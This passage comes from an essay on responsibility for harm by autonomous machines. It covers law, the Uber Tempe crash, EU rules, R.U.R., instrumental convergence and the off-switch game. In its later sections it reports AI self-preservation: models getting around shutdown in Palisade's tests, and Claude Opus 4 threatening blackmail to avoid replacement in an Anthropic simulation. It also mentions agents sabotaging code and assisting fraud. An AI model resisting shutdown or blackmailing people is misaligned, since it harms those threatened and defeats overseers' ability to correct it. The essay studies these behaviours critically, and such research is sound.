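The lift company does not know who tomorrow's passenger will be, but it knows there will probably be one. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so cannot settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A bottler who knows that one bottle in a million bursts should use thicker glass if it is cheap, even without knowing who would be hurt. The lift company could likewise add a hand-written rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias's argument therefore applies only to the harm that remains after everybody has taken reasonable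 precautions.

The fourth step is also dated. Matthias thought that useful machines would have to learn during operation, but many developers freeze the weights before release, so a person decides when the machine's behaviour changes and can test each new version first. This narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it, because tests reveal only part of what the machine will do.

### Weapons that choose their targets

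In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or mistook them for somebody else. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

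Sparrow asks whether we could put the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine on trial for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army of the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict, he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, but a shell does not select its target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent.

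Sparrow also thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. It follows that armies should not use such weapons, apparently even if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers.

He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison helps his case less than he suggests. Recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what each child did. States could similarly punish officers for deploying a weapon that nobody can control, whatever it does.

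The argument also applies only to machines with far more autonomy than those of 2007. Sparrow grants that those machines were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. He accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for some time, but he expects the speed of combat and attacks on radio links to push armies into dropping that requirement. Drone makers have since moved partly in that direction in response to jamming in Ukraine, and some drones can now follow a target without a radio link after a person has selected it.

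### Slaves, dogs, children and companies

Lawyers have dealt with unpredictable agents since antiquity, and the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo drew on this history in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). If a Roman slave stole something or injured somebody, the victim could sue the master, who had to pay damages or hand over the slave. The master was liable even if he could not have foreseen the act.

The Romans had separate rules for business. Nobody could enforce an agreement against a slave, which made it unwise to trade with one. *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, an article for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, explains that Roman law developed ways for slaves to trade on their masters' behalf that protected both the masters and their trading partners. The most important was the *peculium*, a fund that the master let the slave manage. A creditor could generally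 claim up to its value. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* takes up Pagallo's suggestion of a "digital peculium" for robots, on the grounds that it is too early to make them legal persons.

The comparison with Roman slaves is useful for compensation, because a fund attached to a robot could pay its victims, but it fails for blame. Slaves were people whom the law treated as property, and they could understand an order and fear punishment. A robot will not take more care to protect its fund. Limiting claims to the value of the fund would also benefit robot owners, as it did Roman masters, by leaving victims to bear the rest of the loss.

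Under Roman law, the owner of an ox that gored somebody could either pay for the harm or surrender the animal. Modern English law makes the keeper of a tiger liable for any harm it does, while the liability of a dog's keeper depends largely on what the keeper knew about that dog. This test works because a dog's past behaviour is some guide to its future behaviour, but a software update can change a robot overnight. Unlike a dog, however, a robot was designed by a company that its victim can sue.

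Countries have different rules about who pays when a child unpredictably causes harm. English parents are usually liable only if they supervised the child carelessly, while French courts make parents pay even if they did nothing wrong. Lawmakers can evidently decide who pays without first settling who had control. But children gradually become responsible for themselves, and nobody can say when, if ever, a robot would.

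Companies are perhaps the closest precedent for giving a robot legal status, since a company can own property, sign contracts and pay fines without having a mind. So many people can contribute to a company's decisions that no single person is clearly at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The comparison fails because a company has directors and shareholders who notice when it has to pay a fine. A robot with the same legal status would have no such people unless lawmakers required them, and its manufacturer could use the robot's separate status to protect its own money from claims.

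These precedents undermine the first step of Matthias's argument as it applies to compensation, because people have often had to pay for harm they could not control. The step is more plausible for blame, since few people would morally blame a French parent because a well-supervised child broke a window. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this difference.

### Several gaps, or none

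Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that a computer suggested. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, for instance because a private firm built the system they rely on. An active responsibility gap arises when engineers, managers or users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

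Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and companies had already produced it through the problem of many hands. Learning makes a machine's behaviour harder to understand and predict, so the gap seems to be an old problem that learning can make worse. They recommend designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to human reasons and fit human abilities, which they call meaningful human control. This is a reasonable aim, but it is harder to check than whether a robot has a safety fence.

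Others deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that the ways we hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. People can demand an explanation, an apology or a change of design without first proving that somebody foresaw the exact harm. But this flexibility can also lead people to blame the wrong person, as happened with Justine.

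In 2022, Peter Königs accepted that responsibility gaps may occur but argued that we need not worry much about them. They arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, he said, so engineers still have every reason to take care. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this position is contradictory, because responsibility is a good thing and a lack of it must therefore be bad, just as a calamity must bother somebody.

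Champagne's reply shows at most that a gap is bad to some degree, which Königs could readily admit. The reply also depends on what "autonomous" means. Champagne means machines with something like free will, whose choices have no causal link to their builders, and he says that nobody has built one yet. The behaviour of existing learning machines comes from their makers' choices of data, rewards and tests, even though the makers cannot predict all of it. The makers can therefore be careless in those choices.

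In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. People sometimes face choices with no good option, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, and letting a machine choose could relieve them of a heavy burden. But somebody would still have to decide which choices are tragic enough to hand over, and a hospital could use the same argument to avoid questions about why it had so few beds.

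Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed in 2023 speaking of control gaps instead. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe the proposal in *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), a control gap exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally tolerable, and any harm from a machine below that threshold is an accident for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than most is still responsible for any wrong he commits. This is true of the employee, but a machine cannot commit a wrong in that sense, so there is nothing to excuse unless the people behind it were at fault. A more awkward question for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp is who sets the threshold, since a company may tolerate a risk that falls mainly on pedestrians.

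Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose settling responsibility before the machine starts. In their view, a robot has no right to act freely, so its user has to lend it their own right and answer for what it does. That may suit an army, but it seems unfair to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who knows nothing about the software and cannot correct it.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of this quarrel is "old wine in new bottles". In 1962, the philosopher Peter Strawson argued that being responsible depends on our practices of holding people responsible, including reactions such as resentment. Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed the reverse, that others may blame a person only if that person already has certain abilities, such as control. Oimann and Tollon found only the older view among writers who believe in a responsibility gap. If they are right,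 better knowledge of robots will not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what responsibility is.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. The table summarises what the car's software recorded. Every label after the first came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

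| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later switching between vehicle and other | Driving along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
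| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so she kept appearing to stand still although she was walking steadily across the road. The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," according to the investigators' finding quoted in Fortune (2019).

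The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive also reported. It then delayed any braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften a crash. The car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

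A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. At 45 mph, the speed at which the car approached, it covers about 20 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

At 2.6 seconds before impact it was still about 50 metres away. At 1.2 seconds it was about 24 metres away and could not have stopped, but if it had started braking at once, its speed at impact would have been

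√(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 metres a second

or about 18 mph. Real brakes need a moment to take hold, so the true figure would have been somewhat higher, though Herzberg would also have had slightly longer to get clear.

Learning probably contributed to the changing labels, since engineers usually train a network to tell a bicycle from a car. The other faults were design decisions. Engineers chose to discard the earlier positions, wait one second, and leave out people who cross away from a crosswalk. They could find and change each of these choices afterwards. According to Fortune, Uber claimed to investigators, after studying the crash, that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

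Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

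The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone for most of the last few seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber did not adequately guard against this. The NTSB also mentioned Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had affected her judgement.

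Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an outcome, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike Justine, Vasquez had done something wrong, but she had no say in the software's design or in how many people sat in the car.

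Several people could have foreseen the danger and done something about it, so the crash was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility much better. Ordinary management mattered most, and a hand-written program with the same one-second delay could also have killed her. But this is a single, early case. Taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so after a similar crash there would be no operator to prosecute, and a company with better procedures might have no obvious failing either.

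### How European lawmakers answered

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics opens with the old stories of Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion's statue, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. The Parliament argued that traditional liability rules would not be enough for robots that make their own decisions. Among other things, it asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

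In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood, arguing that the idea rested on a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. The resolution was only a request, and the Commission did not take up the idea. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove that somebody was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

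The laws the European Union did pass are less dramatic and probably more useful. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* describes an approach in which lawmakers treat rules as tools for achieving certain ends and worry less about whether they fit a consistent system of norms. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is an example. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software as well as physical goods, and victims have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

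Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. This almost directly answers Matthias, because it holds the manufacturer liable for unpredictable behaviour instead of excusing it. Where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one if the victim shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

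Part of the gap remains. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so Matthias's stranded executive would get nothing. Victims also depend on the manufacturer being able to pay, which is less likely if insurers exclude AI from their policies.

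The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to prevent accidents. An independent body must assess any part that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and performs a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near. By contrast, manufacturers may certify most machines themselves. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within the task and space defined for them, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

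A fence stops a robot arm whether or not the arm learns, so it makes sense for the regulation to be strict where the safeguard itself depends on learning. One weakness is the phrase "self-evolving", since lawyers could argue over whether it includes a network whose weights were frozen before sale.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the new rules on product liability.

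The known safeguards mostly pass the safeguard test for compensation, because lawmakers can make somebody pay without proof that anybody foresaw the harm. Blame is harder to assign, and sometimes nobody may deserve any. But it is too early to conclude that when a company has left out an obvious precaution, as Uber did. Lawmakers can reduce the number of doubtful cases by requiring companies to record what their machines do and who approved each update.

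## Machines that resist their makers

The European rule that people must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at any time is useful only if the machine does not resist correction, as it does in many of the old stories. A machine might resist its makers because it resents them, because it needs to keep running to reach its goals, or because it imitates the rebellious machines in the texts it learned from. Each explanation needs different evidence. The most famous story about robots contains two of them.

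### What moves Čapek's robots

*R.U.R.* takes place on an island where the company Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial workers. They are made of living tissue, not metal, and look like people. Helena, a president's daughter, arrives hoping to free them. She marries Domin, the general manager, who finds the idea of a robot revolt absurd.

Ten years later, robots do much of the world's work. American workers have smashed some, people have armed the robots against those workers, and governments have turned robots into soldiers. Children are no longer being born. Then a robot organisation declares humanity its enemy and orders all robots to kill everyone, spare the factories and go back to work. The robots on the island kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. But robots cannot reproduce, and Helena has burnt the instructions for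 making them, so they begin to die out too. At the end two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the besieged managers argue about whose fault the robots' revolt is. Dr Gall, a scientist, confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable. Helena had asked him to give them souls, because she thought robots would hate people less if they were more human. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one robot in a million. He blames the sheer number of robots and the customers who kept ordering them. But Radius, the leader of the revolt, is one of the altered robots, so Gall's few changes could have been enough to start it if the others followed him.

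Radius works in the library, where Helena placed him so that he could read everything. One morning he smashes some statues, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be master over people. He would rather go to the stamping mill, where the factory grinds up faulty robots, than serve anyone. But when Gall tells him that he is going there, his heart flutters with fear. After the massacre, Alquist asks the robots why they did it. Radius tells him to read history, and says that anyone who wants to be human has to slaughter and dominate.

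Radius has two motives. He resents having a master, and he copies what people did in the past. Only the resentment requires feelings, since he could learn what people did from the books in a library. Most later robot stories took up the resentment. Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a web page about the play at Seton Hill University, quotes his reply to a public discussion in London, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

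### The Frankenstein complex and the fear of slaves

Isaac Asimov thought *R.U.R.* was a terribly bad play that deserved to be remembered only for the word "robot". He called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote many of his stories against it. He saw a robot as an engineered product whose makers would build in safeguards, just as knife makers add handles.

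Asimov's safeguards were the three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must also protect its own existence, unless that would break either of the other two. Because self-preservation ranks last, a robot ordered to shut down will normally do so. But somebody has to build this ranking into the machine, and developers of a learning machine can only train it towards such a ranking and then test whether the training worked.

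Some scholars have asked why the fear persists. The literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur traces artificial servants to Aristotle, who imagined tools that did their own work, so that masters would need no slaves. LaGrandeur interprets such servants as artificial slaves, and the fear of them as a master's fear of servants stronger than he is. Michael Szollosy, who studies robots in popular culture, argues from psychoanalysis that people project onto robots what they fear in themselves, including their violence and the sense that modern life is turning them into machines.

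*R.U.R.* strongly supports LaGrandeur's reading. The Czech word *robota* means the forced labour of serfs. Domin says he wanted to turn humanity into an aristocracy that lives off "millions of mechanical slaves." Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, and the robots' manifesto sounds like a call to the workers of the world.

Explaining where a fear comes from does not show whether it is justified, so these theories are useful mainly for identifying which part of the story assumes that machines are like people. Enslaved people revolt because they suffer and can imagine a better life. If a machine has no feelings, there is no reason to expect it to revolt because we overwork it, but it could still resist for some other reason.

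### Resistance without resentment

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. The robot need not fear death or dislike its owner. It is almost the opposite of Radius, who would rather be destroyed than go on working.

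The same reasoning seems to apply to a robot that fetches coffee or one that sorts rubbish, since almost any task goes better if the machine is running. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, including survival.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a robot can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and then choose one of three rooms. Give each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently in the same way. Each is equally likely to be the best, so letting itself be switched off is the robot's best choice for only a quarter of the possible sets of values. With n rooms,

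P(staying on is best) = n / (n + 1)

and the more a running robot can do, the more goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a much wider range of situations.

These results show that most possible goals favour survival, but developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. If every developer trained robots to value shutting down when told to, it would not matter what most other goals favour. The theorems also describe the best possible way to pursue a goal, while a trained machine may follow a clumsy habit that scored well in training.

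The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected in 2024 that the argument is weak even if the goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence* he used decision theory to show that a rational agent with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He found no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. A machine usually has more choices while it is on, so part of Omohundro's argument still holds. Gallow's main objection is that a slight tendency across all possible desires is little guide to how strongly any particular machine would resist being switched off.

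Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out two further gaps in the argument that machines would resist shutdown. First, an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Survival might help it fetch the coffee but conflict with its goal of doing what its owner asks, so its behavior depends on how much weight each goal has. Second, the argument has to show that machines would resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals that survival is supposed to serve.

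Thorstad also examines a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley imagines an agent with an off button that somebody may press, and the agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely or leave the button alone. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

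Thorstad answers with a story about his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog would still rather eat it, which shows that a willingness to stop can coexist with a wish to continue. A machine might similarly prefer to keep working and still stop on request. The story doesn't show that developers can train this willingness reliably, and many dogs disobey the same command.

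### The off-switch game

One proposal aims to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once without consulting the human, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

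Suppose that the human knows U and decides sensibly. She will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot does not know U and has to use averages over what it thinks possible, written E. Its gain from deferring to her is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without her.

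Take a gardening robot that is about to cut down a tree. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants the tree gone, in which case cutting it down is worth +10, and a 40% chance that it is her favourite, in which case U is −20. Its options are worth

acting alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The gain from deferring is 6 − 0 = 6. The robot lets the owner decide because she has information it needs, and it gets that information through the off switch.

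If the robot is certain, this reason disappears. A robot that is sure U is +10 expects 10 from acting alone and 10 from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring, and even a slight disadvantage to asking will make it go ahead. This does no harm if the robot is right, but if it is mistaken, it will cut down her favourite tree without waiting.

Mistakes by the human matter too. Say that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way she ought to decide. A fairly confident robot, which thinks there is a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −20, expects 8.5 from acting alone. Deferring is worth

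(1 − e) × 0.95 × 10 + e × 0.05 × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5e

which is less than 8.5 as soon as e is above about 9.5%. So if the owner is wrong more than about one time in ten, this robot does better by ignoring her. The first, less confident robot never has that reason. If the owner became too unreliable, it would simply switch itself off, since acting alone is worth less than nothing to it.

A machine is therefore dangerous when it is confident in its own judgement and doubts people's. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the original finding that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain about what she wants and knows that she is irrational. Sometimes the robot would be right to resist. A driverless car on a motorway, for example, shouldn't stop because a toddler has pressed a button. But engineers can't rely on the machine to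 tell a toddler from a competent adult who disagrees with it.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, which is the hardest part to achieve. The cleaning robot that covers its camera is trying to raise its score, and it gains nothing by asking its owner because she knows nothing about the score that it needs to find out. Today's language models also do not normally make calculations like these before they act. The game is better understood as advice to designers to leave a machine unsure about its goals than as a prediction of what existing models will do, which requires experiments.

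### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they would soon be shut down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and went on to later problems. According to Thorstad, who reviews the study, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

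These models had been told to finish a task, but not that shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only after the researchers told it that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

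Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carried out the best-known test in 2025. It gave Claude Opus 4 control of an invented company's email system. The emails showed that another system was about to replace the model and that the person responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off. The rate reached 96% in some versions of the test, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

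The testers had deliberately left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. According to Anthropic's safety report, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. The 96% rate therefore applies only to the situation the testers constructed. It is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where it would usually have other options.

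Anthropic stressed that every case took place in a simulation, and said in 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. It also reported that the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This suggests that play-acting did not inflate the figures, although what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what it has detected.

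The later paper *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures other than blackmail in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These failures are serious, but not every kind of disobedience is evidence of a drive to survive, since an agent can help with fraud without caring whether anybody switches it off.

### Ambiguous orders and talking apes

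In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, investigated whether the models Palisade tested had resisted shutdown because they were given conflicting instructions, one to finish their work and another to allow a shutdown, with no clear priority between them. When they gave three leading models clearer instructions that explained how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would wipe them out and replace them.

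That second result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, because a person who feared death would resist more on learning that it was permanent. The models seem to have been trying to get past an obstacle to their task, and they stopped once it was clear that their users did not want them to continue. This behavior is closer to that of Omohundro's chess robot than to that of Radius, though the chess robot would have been harder to stop.

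Confusion does not easily explain all of Palisade's results, because Grok 4 resisted two-thirds of the time even after the researchers had told it that shutdown came before its task. People in a hurry also give ambiguous orders, so an off switch should not depend on careful wording. Even the final 2% resistance rate would be unacceptable in a factory, where an emergency stop that failed that often would not pass inspection.

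Thorstad grants that the study shows some resistance in some models, but he doubts that much can be concluded from it about catastrophe. None of the tasks involved significant harm, this was a single study of one kind of task, and once the models were told to comply, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for the models of 2025. But the three that resisted most without the instruction were also the most capable of the thirteen, which is a reason to repeat the test on newer models before being reassured by the average.

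Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a machine's makers do not share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They see the same risks in the research on scheming.

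The most famous of those apes, a chimpanzee called Nim, learned to make many signs. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely repeating what his teachers had just signed. The blackmail test raises a similar doubt about how much of the plot came from the model, since the testers supplied the threat, the secret and the lack of alternatives.

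Researchers can answer some of this criticism by measuring how often models resist. Palisade went beyond anecdote by reporting rates under several different instructions, and the differences between them were informative. For a safety engineer, a stop has failed if the machine keeps running, whatever its motive. But anyone who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation needs to know why it resisted in the old one. A drive to survive, a habit of finishing tasks and a misread instruction would each lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues are right that researchers cannot distinguish these causes from a rate without a theory.

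### Machines that have read the stories

When an agent reads in an inbox that it is about to be replaced, and finds a guilty secret there too, its situation resembles a familiar thriller plot. Language models learn from text that includes *R.U.R.*, summaries of robot films and decades of argument about whether AI will destroy humanity. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue this story as novelists usually do.

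In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test of this idea. They trained small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of forbidden terms to filter out most discussion of AI and of hostile intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter affected about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training.

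Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and the other's described systems that behaved well. The documents included news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was bad but tempting, for example because it would help the assistant avoid shutdown or gain resources. Another language model had written the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The extra documents covered situations like those in the article questions. The researchers held back the textbook questions to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents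 didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affected these models' choices. Removing it reduced the share of bad choices, and adding good examples reduced it much further, even on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since they raised the rate by only six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time. The 51% could therefore come from a model with no consistent preference rather than one that favored bad choices.

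Developers do not release models in this raw state, so Tice and colleagues next gave all four the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen good examples. But the model that had read about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, however, the harm lasted in some versions. The effect of bad examples therefore depends on when the model reads them, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

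The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and the models were far smaller than those that companies sell. Training was so expensive that the researchers could not repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance. Good examples also did not stop narrow training on bad advice from causing wider misbehaviour. The main weakness for the question about fiction is that the filter removed news and safety research as well as stories, so the results cover writing about AI in general and do not isolate the effect of fiction.

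In May 2026, Anthropic blamed the same kind of text for the blackmail. It said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," The Indian Express reported. Its researchers had first suspected that later training was rewarding the behaviour. They concluded that it came from the initial training on text, and that the later training, mostly ordinary chat, had failed to discourage it. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports that, according to the company's technical post, the model had most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction stories.

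Part of Anthropic's remedy was to train models on computer-written stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. The models behaved better in its tests, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour to zero, although the conversations did not resemble the test. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Anthropic's models have not resorted to blackmail in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025.

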